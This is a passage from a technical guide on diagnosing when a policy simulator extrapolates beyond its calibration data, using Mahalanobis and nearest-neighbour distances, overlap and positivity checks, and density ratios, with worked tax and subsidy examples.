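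*Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) shows that outliers can prevent the ordinary Mahalanobis distance from detecting them. In data on two constituents of 59 Italian wines, the ordinary distance revealed three mild outliers and a robust version revealed eight. With all 13 constituents, the ordinary distance revealed none, while the robust version showed seven clear outliers.

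The robust version finds the subset of observations, at least half of them, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, which is roughly the most compact subset. It computes the centre and spread from that subset, then usually recomputes them from all observations that are not too far from that centre. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) reports that the method can withstand up to half of the observations being outliers, and cites an estimate that 10 per cent outliers is quite common in practice.

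Greater robustness reduces precision. According to Hubert and colleagues, the most robust setting with two variables has an efficiency of only 6 per cent in estimating variances from normal data, so 200 region-years give about as much precision as 12 would with a fully efficient estimator. The recomputation raises the efficiency to 45.5 per cent, equivalent to about 91 region-years. Hubert and colleagues also recommend at least five observations per variable.

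For policy work, a more serious problem is that the robust method may discard rare but genuine conditions such as recessions. Etherington (2021), in *Mahalanobis distances for ecological niche modelling and outlier detection*, compared robust and ordinary covariance estimates on simulated records of an imaginary species. The robust estimates did better when the records contained errors. The ordinary ones did better with fewer than about 50 records, or when at least half the records came from a biased sample and the robust method kept only 55 per cent of the data. Keeping 95 per cent removed the disadvantage under bias and still helped when fewer than about 20 per cent of records were wrong. That proportion seems a sensible starting point for economic data, where extreme years are more often real than mistaken.

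**Too many variables.** If there are at least as many variables as observations, S has no inverse and D² does not exist. An accounting identity has the same effect, but dropping one of the variables it connects fixes this. D² becomes inflated well before the number of variables reaches the number of observations. With 200 region-years and 100 variables, a new observation from the same normal population has an average D² of about 204, while the chi-square reference has a mean of 100, so an analyst using that reference would judge almost every ordinary state to be remote. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a system that flags unfamiliar situations for a robot. Mahalanobis distance detected all of them at every threshold but was prone to overfitting the calibration data.

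The standard fix is shrinkage, which averages S with a simpler matrix, such as one with the same variances and no correlations. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) tested it on recognising requests that a chatbot was not built to handle. With five examples per category, shrunken matrices did better on every data set, but the ordinary matrix was competitive with 1,500 examples for 768 variables.

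Shrinkage can also understate how far an unfamiliar combination of policies lies from the data. If it reduces the correlation in the tax example from −0.8 to −0.6, the D² of the unfamiliar combination falls from 10 to 5 and that of the familiar one rises from 1.1 to 1.25. Methods that choose the amount of shrinkage from the data limit this effect when there are many observations.

### Distance to the nearest observations

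Unlike these repairs, the k-nearest-neighbour distance does not use an ellipse. The analyst measures the distance from the proposed state to every observation and reports the k-th smallest, or the average of the k smallest. In the example with two tax regimes, a rate of 30 per cent is at least 5 points from every observation, so its distance is correctly large. The method works equally well on curved data and on data split into separate groups. *An experimental evaluation of novelty detection methods* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2014) compared it with three other widely used methods on ten data sets, and it was competitive with them overall.

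The analyst must choose k and a scale for each variable. With k = 1, the single wartime year would make a 60 per cent tax rate look familiar, but with k = 5 it would not. Without rescaling, the variables with the largest variance dominate the distance, whether or not they matter for the outcome. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes this problem in image data. One solution is to measure the distance to each observation with the Mahalanobis formula, replacing the average m with that observation. This accounts for correlations without treating the centre as the most familiar place, but the analyst again faces the difficulties of estimating S.

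When the observations are region-years, the five nearest may all come from one region, because successive years in the same region are so alike. Counting at most one year from each region is safer.

In many dimensions, all observations become about equally far away, which makes nearest-neighbour distance less informative. With 100 independent variables, each with a standard deviation of 1, the distance between two randomly drawn states is typically 14.1, with a standard deviation of about 1. If a policy moves one variable, such as the tax rate, five standard deviations from its average, the typical distance to the data rises only to about 15.0, a change that ordinary variation could hide. As with the convex hull, the best remedy is to use only the variables that the simulator's prediction depends on.

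### New values and new combinations

A state can be unfamiliar because one variable is outside its recorded range or because familiar values occur in a new combination. Ecologists distinguish the two when they take a model of where a species lives, fitted in one region, and apply it to another. *Predicting to new environments* (2012) warned that analysts tend to overlook new combinations. *Here be dragons* (Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber, 2014) introduced a tool, ExDet, that detects both. In its study of an Australian shrub, 10,785 points on the world map were within the reference range of every climate variable, but 6,617 of them had combinations that departed from the correlations in the reference data.

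ExDet first checks whether each variable is within its range. If any are outside, it divides each excess by the width of that variable's range, adds the results and makes the total negative. A tax rate of 44 per cent with 45 hours exceeds the recorded ranges by 4/20 and 3/12 of their widths, so it scores −0.45. An older measure called MESS counts only the variable that is farthest outside, according to the documentation for *r.exdet*, a version of ExDet for the GRASS mapping software. If every variable is within its range, ExDet divides the state's D² by the largest D² of any observation. A score above 1 indicates a new combination.

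The rule that sets a 36 per cent tax rate at 40 hours gives a D² of 44.6. Dividing this by the largest D² in the data, 30.9, gives a score of 1.44, so the combination counts as new. The state at 33 per cent and 37.8 hours scores 0.32 and counts as familiar.

This cut-off, which Bouchet also uses in the updated code for *EXtrapolation DETection tool*, is lenient and depends on a single observation. When the data include the wartime year, the largest D² rises to 116 and the new rule's D² falls to 21, so the rule's score drops from 1.44 to 0.18. Adding variables can have a similar effect. In a sperm whale study that accompanies dsmextra, a software package that includes ExDet, three variables produced 213 new combinations and five produced only 45. Adding a variable can never reduce a state's D², so most of the fall in new combinations must come from a higher cut-off.

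The two kinds of novelty require different evidence. For a 50 per cent tax rate, the analyst must extrapolate the response to taxes beyond the data, and evidence from a country with higher taxes might help. For a familiar tax rate with unfamiliar hours, the analyst needs to know whether people who work long hours respond differently to taxes. If they do not, a simulator that adds separate effects of taxes and hours may still predict well, provided the data contain enough independent variation to estimate both.

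### Scoring every simulated state

A policy leads to many states, and their average can be close to the calibration data even when most of them are far from it. If a rule moves a region back and forth between 33 per cent with 37.8 hours and 27 per cent with 34.2 hours, the average state is at the centre of the data and has a D² of zero, but both states the region reaches have a D² of 10.

The analyst should run the simulator many times with different random shocks, compute the distance for each region in each year, and report the share of these states beyond a cut-off. A common cut-off is the value that 5 per cent of normal data would exceed, which for two variables is a squared Mahalanobis distance of 5.99. If the data are not normal, the analyst can use the value that 5 per cent of the actual observations exceed. Where held-out data exist, a cut-off based on prediction errors in those data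 is better still.

In the example's tax rule, k sets how strongly the tax rate responds to hours. This rule shows how much information an average can leave out. Suppose hours are normally distributed with the same mean and spread as in the data, and change little from year to year.

| Rule | D² of the average state | Average D² of all states | Share of states beyond 5.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 30 per cent rate (k = 0) | 0 | 2.8 | 14% |
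| k = 0.5 | 0 | 4.4 | 24% |
| k = 1.5 | 0 | 9.0 | 42% |

Taxes and hours rise together under the two responsive rules but moved in opposite directions in the data, so a stronger response produces more states unlike those in the data. Even under the fixed rate, the share of such states exceeds the 5 per cent benchmark, because fixing the rate removes the usual correlation between taxes and hours. A simulator in which hours respond to taxes would give different shares.

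Reporting the share for each year separately also helps, since a policy may start among familiar states and leave them later. A policy can have a low share without reproducing the past pattern of states. For example, a rule that held every region at 30 per cent and 36 hours forever would have a share of zero. Only a comparison of the whole distributions can check whether the pattern is reproduced.

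## Overlap: whether the data contain the policy's actions in the same circumstances

A policy can keep a region among familiar states and still do something there that no government has done before. Overlap, also called positivity, is the condition that excludes this. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and b(a | s) for the propensity, the probability of that action in the data. Overlap holds for a policy if

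b(a | s) > 0 wherever π(a | s) > 0,

in every state s that occurs in the data. Actions the policy never takes don't matter. Ring and Schomaker (2025), in *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues*, give the example of a policy under which women take 5 grams of a drug and men take 3. Women must have had some chance of taking 5 grams in the data, and men some chance of taking 3. Whether any man ever took 5 grams is irrelevant.

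Where there is overlap, a long enough record shows what happened after the government took the same action in the same circumstances, provided the state includes everything that influenced both the government's choice and the outcome. Without overlap, the prediction depends on the simulator's equations.

### One record, three policies

Suppose that regions in the tax example can also pay employers a wage subsidy, and that they mostly did so when working hours were short. The analyst sorts the 200 region-years by hours and considers three policies: paying the subsidy everywhere, paying it only when hours are shortest, and doubling the odds of paying it at every level of hours.

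The analyst can estimate a policy's average outcome from the record alone by reweighting the observations so that each action is as common in each state as it would be under the policy. An observation's weight is the probability of its action under the policy divided by the propensity. The last three columns show the weight on each subsidised region-year.

| Weekly hours | Region-years | With a subsidy | Subsidy everywhere | Subsidy only at shortest hours | Odds doubled |
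|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 50 | 25 (50%) | 2 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Middle | 100 | 20 (20%) | 5 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Longest | 50 | 1 (2%) | 50 | 0 | 1.96 |

At the longest hours, subsidizing every region gives a weight of 1/0.02 = 50, so a single subsidized region-year stands in for 50. If that region had an unusually good year for some other reason, the estimate would include that as an effect of the subsidy. Doubling the odds from 2:98 to 4:98 raises the probability of a subsidy from 2 to 3.92 per cent and gives a weight of 1.96. The second policy never pays a subsidy when hours are long, so the shortage of subsidized cases at those hours doesn't affect it. The data are the same in all three columns, so it makes little sense to say that a data set "has overlap" without naming a policy.

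The weight of 50 is uncertain. With one subsidy in 50 independent region-years, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true propensity runs from 0.05 to 10.6 per cent, which corresponds to weights from about 9 to 2,000.

A simulator does not use these weights, and its predictions don't become erratic when overlap is poor, so the problem is easier to miss. The weights are still worth computing because they show how much past data supports each part of the prediction.

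### Checking a yes-or-no action

The usual first step is to estimate each observation's propensity from the state variables and plot separate histograms for cases with and without the action. Karim (2026), in *Three routes to one answer*, does this for 1,566 people in an American health survey, of whom 403 had given up smoking. The curves for quitters and continuing smokers nearly coincide, and every estimated propensity falls between 0.044 and 0.759. A policy under which everyone quit would therefore give no one a weight above 23. Karim had planned to limit weights to 40 by capping the propensities at 0.025 and 0.975, but no estimate fell outside that range.

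Karim calls such a plot reassuring but not conclusive, because a single score cannot show that every region of the state space contains both groups. The plot also depends on the propensity model. An overfitted model can produce extreme propensities even where overlap is adequate, and a model that omits an important interaction can hide a group that never received the treatment.

*Sample size and power calculations for causal inference of observational studies* (2025) summarizes the comparison as a coefficient between 0 and 1, which approaches 1 as the two groups' propensity distributions converge. The paper rates overlap as good above 0.95 and very poor below 0.8. The coefficient compares treated with untreated cases regardless of the policy, so all three subsidy policies would get the same rating.

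Trimming drops the observations with extreme propensities. Crump and co-authors proposed a cut-off that minimises the variance of the estimated average effect among the remaining cases, according to *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (2019). In the subsidy example, a cut-off of 10 per cent would remove all 50 region-years with the longest hours and reduce the largest weight from 50 to 5. But the estimate would concern only the other 150 region-years, so it would not tell a ministry what subsidies do in a boom. Overlap weighting avoids a sharp cut-off by weighting each case by the probability of the action it did not receive. *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved* (2026) recommends it for estimating effects among patients at clinical equipoise, those who might reasonably have received either treatment. Overlap weighting also changes the population that the estimate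 describes. The longest-hours group is a quarter of the record but would make up only 3 per cent of the reweighted population.

Unlike trimming, a decision tree can give a policymaker a description in words of the cases the data fail to cover. It splits the data repeatedly at cut-offs on the state variables and could return a description such as "hours above 37: one subsidy in 50 region-years". Ring and Schomaker describe one such method, the positivity regression tree of Danelian and co-authors, and an extension to repeated decisions. The analyst must decide in advance how rare an action must be to count as a gap, and so far the methods handle only yes-or-no actions. A tree that uses a few variables at a time may also miss a gap that arises from small differences on many variables.

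None of these methods gives a guarantee about the most extreme propensity. Lei, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free Assessment of Population Overlap in Observational Studies*, give such a guarantee using a statistic they call an O-value. They define the overlap slack, O\*, as the largest number for which every propensity lies between O\* and 1 − O\*. An O-value is an upper confidence bound on O\*, so an O-value of 0.09 at 95 per cent confidence means that some propensities are probably below 9 per cent or above 91 per cent.

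A simple bound can be calculated by hand. If the region-years were independent and the analyst had chosen the longest-hours group in advance, one subsidy in that group's 50 region-years would imply, with 95 per cent confidence, that its average propensity is below 9.1 per cent. The lowest propensity cannot exceed the average, so O\* is below 9.1 per cent too. Lei and colleagues automate the search for poor overlap. They fit a propensity model to one half of the data, apply it to the other half, and measure how far the scores of treated and untreated cases differ. Good overlap limits this difference, so a large difference implies a low O\*. The bound is valid even if the propensity model is bad, but a bad model makes it loose.

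A small O-value is strong evidence of poor overlap, but a large one does not show that overlap is good, because the extreme propensities may belong to a group so small that the sample barely includes it. *Testing Limited Overlap* (Ma, Sasaki and Wang, 2024) offers a test whose null hypothesis is that overlap is seriously limited, so a rejection is evidence that it is not. O\* also cannot distinguish a population in which everyone has an extreme propensity from one in which 1 per cent do. It does not depend on the policy, so a low value caused by the longest-hours group would count against a subsidy that is never paid in that group. Finally, the O-value's guarantee requires independent observations, and region-years are not independent.

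Effective sample size does depend on the policy. It is the number of equally weighted observations that would carry as much information as the reweighted data. For the subsidy everywhere, the 46 subsidised region-years have an effective sample size of about 13. The figure is 145 out of 200 for the subsidy at the shortest hours and 184 for doubling the odds. Lei and colleagues also cite a stricter definition, the number of observations multiplied by O\*, which gives 4 if the lowest propensity is 2 per cent.

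The ordinary version has a serious flaw, because it can improve when the data lose evidence the policy needs. Suppose the one subsidised region-year at the longest hours had never occurred. The record would contain no evidence about subsidies in a boom, yet the effective sample size for the subsidy everywhere would rise from 13 to 37.5, because the observation with a weight of 50 would be gone. A check of the weights therefore has to cover every state where the policy would act, including those where nobody took the action.

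Finally, an analyst can test the consequences of poor overlap by simulation. *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption* (Petersen, Porter and colleagues, 2010) presents the parametric bootstrap as a diagnostic. The analyst generates artificial datasets from a fitted model, repeats the estimation on each, and estimates the bias by comparing the results with the answer the model implies. A policy simulator is well suited to this because it can generate records under the old policies, be refitted to them, and predict the new policy. Ring and Schomaker warn that the estimated bias is too low. The estimate also applies only to the estimation method tested, and it cannot separate poor overlap from other kinds of sparse data.

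### Tax rates and other continuous actions

A tax rate is continuous, so there are no treated and untreated groups to compare. The propensity becomes a density, which is hard to estimate when the state has many variables. Ring and Schomaker therefore ask how many past observations are close enough to be informative, which avoids estimating the density.

For each observation, Ring and Schomaker's diagnostic replaces the action with the one the policy would take. It then adds up all the actual observations, counting each as a fraction that shrinks with its distance from the new combination of state and action. The total is the number of effective data points for that combination. The analyst sets the scale by choosing, for each variable, the distance at which an observation counts as half. They suggest one standard deviation for state variables and half a standard deviation for the action,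 with half those distances as a worst case.

In the tax example, the half-distances are 1.8 hours and 1.5 points of tax. For a region at 40 hours, the old rule sets a rate of 32 per cent and the new rule sets 36. A past region-year with 38 hours and a 31 per cent rate counts as 0.31 of an observation for the old rule and 0.0002 for the new one. If the 200 region-years were normally distributed with the spreads and correlation given earlier, the old rule would have about 2.4 effective data points at 40 hours and the new rule 0.05, compared with 61 at the centre of the data. The worst-case scale reduces the old rule's 2.4 to 0.03. The choice of scale can therefore change whether the old rule passes, but the new rule fails on both scales.

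Ring and Schomaker tested the diagnostic on simulated samples of 350 cases, each with a continuous treatment, one yes-or-no background trait and an outcome whose true response they knew. In one version the two groups received largely the same range of treatments, in another their ranges barely met, and in a third there was a gap between them. They then compared several policies:

| Policy | Result |
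|---|---|
| The same dose for everyone | Accurate where the groups overlapped; badly wrong when there was a gap |
| Everyone's dose raised or lowered by the same amount | Depended on extrapolation beyond the observed doses, and failed at smaller shifts when the groups were further apart |
| Low doses raised to a minimum | Accurate until the minimum moved one group outside its own range |
| Doses shifted only if they stayed within the group's observed range | True response within the confidence bounds in all three versions |

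The diagnostic indicated low support where the estimates were wrong, but also in some places where they were accurate. When the groups' dose ranges barely overlapped, it showed poor support for every common dose, yet a parametric model did well because its assumed form was correct. Ring and Schomaker attribute one such success, at doses that only one group had received, to luck, because the trend happened to continue. A policy simulator with the right equations would succeed by the same kind of luck, and the calibration data could not show whether its equations were right.

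Ring and Schomaker's second test used data on 58 children taking efavirenz in a trial of HIV treatment in Zambian and Ugandan children. They asked how often treatment would fail if every child had a given concentration of the drug in the blood. At 1 mg/L, the lower end of the usual target range, only four children had fewer than four effective data points. Three of these were the only children in the sample who had not kept to their treatment, so no choice of concentration would have given them more support. When the children were also separated by how fast they metabolised the drug, the slow metabolisers had almost no support at 1 mg/L, because at the recommended doses their blood levels cannot fall that low within 12 hours. A policy of 4 mg/L for slow metabolisers and 1 mg/L for the others avoids this lack of support, although a doctor would have to judge whether it is worth studying.

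The diagnostic needs no outcome data, so an analyst can use it to choose between policies without being swayed by the results. But it counts fifty near-identical observations on one side of the proposed point as fifty, though they reveal little about the other side. With 100 variables, a past case that matches on 99 but differs on one can also be left out of the count. Ring and Schomaker suggest setting a minimum for each variable, so that a mismatch on one reduces the count by at most, say, 20 per cent.

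### Repeated decisions

Most economic policies act year after year, so overlap must hold at every step. After any history of states and actions that the policy could produce, its next action must have had a positive probability in the data.

Suppose that every region that introduced the subsidy kept it, and that a ministry proposes to pay it in slumps and withdraw it in recoveries. In any single year, some regions with average hours have the subsidy and others don't, so a check that pools the years finds both actions. But no region has ever withdrawn the subsidy, so overlap fails when the first recovery begins. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, addressed a similar problem in texts and videos, where the earlier parts can nearly determine whether a feature appears later. They studied policies that change the probability of the feature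 instead of fixing whether it appears.

One unusual step can leave the rest of a sequence with almost no support. Using the HIV data, Ring and Schomaker compared a constant concentration of 1 mg/L at all four measurements with a sequence of 1, 1, 10 and 1 mg/L. The constant sequence had reasonable support for most children, but the other had almost none from the third measurement onwards, even though the concentration returned to 1 mg/L at the fourth.

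Good overlap in each year also does not guarantee that any region followed the policy for long. If each region had an even chance of a subsidy every year, independently of the past, only about one region in 1,024 would have it for ten years running, and a record of 20 regions would probably contain none. A simulator built on the assumption that next year depends only on the current state and action can combine single years from different regions, but its predictions then depend on that assumption being correct. If a subsidy's effect builds up or wears off over several years, the state has to include how long the subsidy has been in place, and the data will again contain few cases of long subsidies.

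Spreafico (2025), in *Impact of Near-Positivity Violations on IPTW-Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models*, measured how much estimates of a treatment's effect suffer when an action is possible but rare. Spreafico simulated patients with HIV over 40 periods, with treatment decided every fifth period. Treatment was more likely when a patient's CD4 count, a measure of immune health, was low. In one scenario, nine in ten patients always started treatment if their count was below 400 at a checkup, so untreated patients in poor health were rare. Spreafico generated 1,000 data sets of 500 patients and estimated the treatment coefficient, whose true value was −1.5, by weighting with and without truncation, which replaces the most extreme weights with less extreme ones.

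| Weights truncated at | Average estimate | Standard error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | −1.82 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 1st and 99th percentiles | −1.24 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 5th and 95th percentiles | −0.27 | 0.47 | 1.32 |

A coefficient of −1.5 means that starting treatment immediately reduces the odds of dying in the next period by 78 per cent. With the heavier truncation, the average estimate implies a reduction of only 24 per cent. This estimate has the smallest standard error of the three, so an analyst who chose by precision would pick the worst one. In the most severe scenarios, the average results wrongly showed untreated patients surviving longer than treated ones.

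No single level of overlap was safe in every setting. With 1,000 patients and light truncation, the average survival curves were close to the truth when about half the patients had a real chance of receiving either action when in poor health. In a second simulation, with a different outcome model and five visits, 30 per cent was enough. The errors in these simulations come from weighting. A simulator that models outcomes directly would not share them, but it would have just as few untreated patients in poor health to learn from.

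### Why more variables make overlap harder

Adding variables to the state makes it more likely that the data account for everything that influenced both the action and the outcome. It also makes the action easier to predict, which pushes propensities towards 0 and 1. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows how severe this conflict becomes for strict overlap, the requirement that every propensity lies between some fixed number η and 1 − η. Many flexible estimation methods need strict overlap for their guarantees.

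Suppose half of all cases are treated and η is 10 per cent. No combination of characteristics can then be more than nine times as common in one group as in the other. The limit applies to all the variables jointly, however many there are, so each variable on which the groups differ uses up part of a fixed allowance. For independent variables with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, the squared differences between the groups' averages can sum to at most

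1/(η(1 − η)) − 4 = 7.1.

If the groups differ by half a standard deviation on every variable, each one uses 0.25 of the allowance, and strict overlap must fail once there are more than 28. The average difference per variable has to shrink as variables are added:

| Independent variables | Largest possible average difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 |

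With 1,000 variables, the treated and untreated groups must look almost as similar as in a randomised trial. Governments rarely choose policies so haphazardly.

The same paper gives a quick check for strict overlap. If it holds, no method can predict the action from the state with accuracy above 1 − η, here 90 per cent. If a method reaches 99 per cent, at most a tenth of the cases can have propensities between 10 and 90 per cent, so trimming to that range would discard at least nine-tenths of them.

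For a simulator with hundreds of variables per household, this means that the data can seldom support the claim that households similar on every variable faced different policies. Tax and benefit rules reduce overlap further. When the law sets a payment exactly from income and family size, households that match on both receive the same payment, and every propensity is 0 or 1. The only useful variation then comes from differences between regions or changes in the law over time.

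The result matters less if the action depended on only a few of the variables, or on a few underlying factors that many of them reflect. It also matters less if the variables are highly correlated, because each then adds little new information. Economic variables often are, so the table above is probably too pessimistic for most simulators. Strict overlap is also a demanding standard. Even a single normally distributed variable violates it if the groups' averages differ at all, because the propensities approach 0 and 1 far in the tails, where there may be hardly any cases.

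An analyst can also drop variables that predict the action but have no effect on the outcome. If regions tended to introduce subsidies before elections, and elections affect working hours only through the subsidies, adjusting for the election calendar makes propensities more extreme without removing any bias.

### Policies designed to stay within the data

Instead of checking whether a policy has overlap, an analyst can define one that is sure to have it. An incremental intervention, which the statistician Edward Kennedy introduced, multiplies the odds of an action by a chosen factor δ in every state. If the propensity was p, the new probability is

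δp / (1 + (δ − 1)p).

The new probability equals p when p is 0 or 1, so the policy never requires an action that was impossible in the data. For δ above 1, the largest possible weight is δ.

In *Vector incremental treatment effects*, Agniel, Rubinstein and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to several actions at once. This matters for reform packages because six yes-or-no measures have 64 possible combinations, and most records contain only some of them. Their method changes the odds of each measure, uses only combinations that occur in the data, and otherwise stays as close as possible to the past pattern. They applied it to 159,466 people with serious mental illness in New York's Medicaid programme and found that higher odds of receiving six recommended kinds of care were associated with lower total costs and higher outpatient costs.

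Some requests are impossible to meet using only combinations of actions that occur in the data. Suppose 20 per cent of employers receive a subsidy, two-thirds receive training, and none has ever received the subsidy without the training. Multiplying the odds of a subsidy by six and halving the odds of training would give the subsidy to 60 per cent of employers and the training to 50 per cent. At least 10 per cent would then receive the subsidy without the training.

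The objection to incremental interventions is that they answer a different question. Ring and Schomaker consider them a one-sided solution because they secure overlap by giving up the effect the researcher wanted to know, and add that the result can be hard to interpret. Petersen and colleagues say that all the usual remedies, including trimming and dropping variables, move away from the original question to get an answer the data can support. In the subsidy example, doubling the odds raises the subsidised share among regions with the longest hours from 2 to 3.9 per cent, so we learn next to nothing about a law that would subsidise all of them. Laws also usually specify who is entitled to what rather than changing anyone's odds of receiving it.

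Incremental interventions are more useful for finding how far a reform can go before the data can no longer support an estimate. The weight on an action is its new probability divided by its old one, so an analyst who accepts weights of up to 10 can study subsidies for up to 20 per cent of regions at the longest hours. A government could introduce the subsidy by lottery at about that rate and use the results to decide on the next step.

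Even perfect overlap covers only the states in the record. Suppose each region had an even chance of a subsidy in every state, and about half the regions had one at any time. A subsidy everywhere would give no region-year a weight above 2, yet it could raise demand for labour nationwide and push wages and hours to levels no region has experienced. Past propensities do not show how people would respond at those levels.

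## Density ratios and coverage coefficients

A density ratio compares how often a state would occur under the proposed policy with how often it occurs in the data:

w(s) = induced frequency of s / observed frequency of s.

A ratio of 4 means that the policy would make the state four times as common as it is in the record. The weights in the subsidy example were also ratios, but only of action probabilities, and they left the record's mix of states unchanged. To account for both states and actions, the analyst multiplies the two ratios. Suppose a policy makes high unemployment four times as common and always pays a subsidy when it occurs, while past governments paid one in a tenth of such cases. Each recorded case of high unemployment with a subsidy then has a ratio of 4 × 10 = 40.

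### An example with three states

Suppose an analyst sorts the 200 region-years by unemployment, then simulates a new tax rule and counts how often each level occurs.

| Unemployment | Region-years | Observed share | Induced share | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 140 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 6% | 50 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4 |

The ratios always average 1 over the data, because multiplying the observed shares by them gives the induced shares, which sum to 1. Their spread is what grows as the policy moves away from the data. A coverage coefficient summarises the ratios in one number, usually their maximum (here 4) or their mean square under the data:

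0.70 × 0.714² + 0.25 × 1.2² + 0.05 × 4² = 1.52.

Both coefficients equal 1 if the policy leaves every frequency unchanged.

The mean square also gives the effective sample size. Suppose the analyst reweights past outcomes y by w to estimate their average under the policy. If the outcomes are independent with the same variance σ², the weighted average has variance σ² × Σw² / (Σw)². A plain average of m observations has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

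m = (Σw)² / Σw²,

which is n divided by the mean square when the weights average 1. Here it is 200/1.52 = 132 region-years, or 66 per cent of the record.

In the subsidy example, the effective sample size rose when the data no longer included the only subsidised region-year at the longest hours, even though coverage had worsened. The problem is visible in the average weight. Without that observation, the weights for the 200 region-years sum to only 150, so they average 0.75 instead of the 1 expected under full coverage. An analyst should therefore report the average weight next to the effective sample size.

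Small counts make the largest ratios uncertain. The ratio of 4 depends on ten region-years with 10 per cent unemployment. Even if all 200 region-years were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that state's true share would run from about 2.4 to 9 per cent, so the ratio could be from 2.2 to 8.3.

### How much the error can grow

Let e(s)² be the simulator's mean squared error in state s. Its mean squared error under the policy is the average of e(s)² weighted by the induced shares, which is the same as the average of w(s) × e(s)² weighted by the observed shares. Since no w(s) exceeds the maximum,

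mean squared error under the policy ≤ maximum ratio × mean squared error on the data.

The new tax rule can therefore multiply the mean squared error by at most 4. The increase reaches a factor of 4 only if the simulator makes all its errors at 10 per cent unemployment.

The second bound uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. The mean absolute error under the policy is the average of w(s) × |e(s)| over the data, so

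mean absolute error under the policy ≤ √(mean square of w) × root mean squared error on the data.

The factor here is √1.52 = 1.23. Suppose the simulator's predictions of weekly hours are off by 0.5 hours at 4 per cent unemployment, 1 hour at 6 per cent and 2 hours at 10 per cent. The mean squared error rises from 0.625 on the data to 1.225 under the policy, well below the limit of 2.5. Multiplying the root mean squared error on the data, 0.79 hours, by the factor of 1.23 gives a limit of 0.97 hours for the mean absolute error under the policy, which is actually 0.95 hours.

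Both bounds are for the worst case, and the error can fall if the policy makes the states where the simulator does badly rarer. The bounds require the error on the data to be measured on region-years that were not used for fitting, because errors on fitted data are too small. They also require the error in each state to stay the same under the new policy. If a hidden variable changes, as in the childcare example, every ratio can be 1 while the error grows. The bounds apply to predictions one year ahead. A ten-year forecast starts each year from the previous year's prediction, so its errors can accumulate.

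For continuous variables, the maximum ratio is often infinite even when the policy changes little. Suppose tax rates in the data are normally distributed with a mean of 30 per cent and a standard deviation of 3 points, and a policy raises the mean without changing the spread. The ratio then grows without limit as the tax rate rises, but its mean square remains finite and equals e^(δ²) for a shift of δ standard deviations.

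| Average tax rate under the policy | Mean square of the ratio | Factor in the bound on mean absolute error | Effective sample size, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 1 | 200 |
| 33% | 2.7 | 1.65 | 74 |
| 36% | 55 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| 39% | 8,103 | 90 | 0.02 |

All four averages are within the recorded range of 20 to 40 per cent, but the last two leave almost no usable data. The region-years in the earlier examples have heavier tails than a normal distribution, so the true coefficients would probably be smaller. An effective sample size computed from 200 actual weights could never be as low as 0.02, because the formula's minimum is 1. A result close to 1 therefore means only that the data are nearly useless.

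### Estimating the ratio

The analyst can count cases when there are only three states, but with several continuous variables, hardly any two region-years are alike, and each density is hard to estimate separately. A common shortcut is to train a classifier, a model that predicts which of two groups a case belongs to.

1. Run the simulator under the new policy and collect, say, 1,000 simulated region-years.
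2. Mix them with the 200 observed ones and train the classifier to give the probability p that a region-year is simulated.
3. For each observed region-year, compute the odds p/(1 − p).
4. Multiply the odds by 200/1,000 to correct for the different sample sizes.

In the three-state example, 200 simulated and 10 observed region-years have 10 per cent unemployment. A perfect classifier gives p = 200/210, so the odds are 20 and the corrected ratio is 4. At 4 per cent unemployment there are 500 simulated and 140 observed region-years, so the odds are 3.57 and the corrected ratio is 0.71.

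The method needs accurate probabilities, not just correct classifications. One check is that the ratios average about 1 over observed region-years held out of training. All years of a region should be held out together, since a classifier can recognise a region from its other years. If the classifier cannot separate simulated from observed states, the two distributions may be alike, or the classifier may be too simple to detect the difference.

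Other methods fit the ratio directly. KLIEP, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, builds w from a sum of smooth bumps. It chooses their heights to make the average logarithm of w over the simulated states as large as possible, while keeping the average of w over the observed states at 1. Unconstrained least-squares importance fitting (uLSIF) minimises

½ × (average of w² over the observed states) − (average of w over the simulated states).

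For the state with 10 per cent unemployment, this means minimising ½ × 0.05 × w² − 0.20 × w, which gives w = 0.20/0.05 = 4. With a sum of bumps, the problem becomes a set of linear equations that a computer solves in one step. The solution can include negative ratios, which are impossible, so analysts usually set them to zero.

### When the two samples barely meet

All these methods do worst in states with little or no calibration data, which is where the analyst most needs a warning. If no observed region-year had 10 per cent unemployment, the least-squares problem for that state would be to minimise −0.20 × w, which has no minimum. The fitted ratio would then depend on the penalty the analyst had added to keep it finite.

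Classifiers have the same problem. If every simulated tax rate is above every observed one, a logistic regression separates the two groups perfectly, and making its curve steeper always improves the fit. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) considers two normal distributions with means m and −m and standard deviation 1. The true slope of the log ratio is 2m, but the fitted slope grows without bound when the samples do not overlap.

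Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call such a gap a density chasm. A classifier can be almost perfectly accurate there and still give a poor estimate of the ratio. They found that estimates are typically good when the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio under the policy, is below about 20 nats (units of natural logarithm). A policy that changes many variables can easily exceed that. Shifting 40 independent, normally distributed variables by one standard deviation each already gives a divergence of 20 nats.

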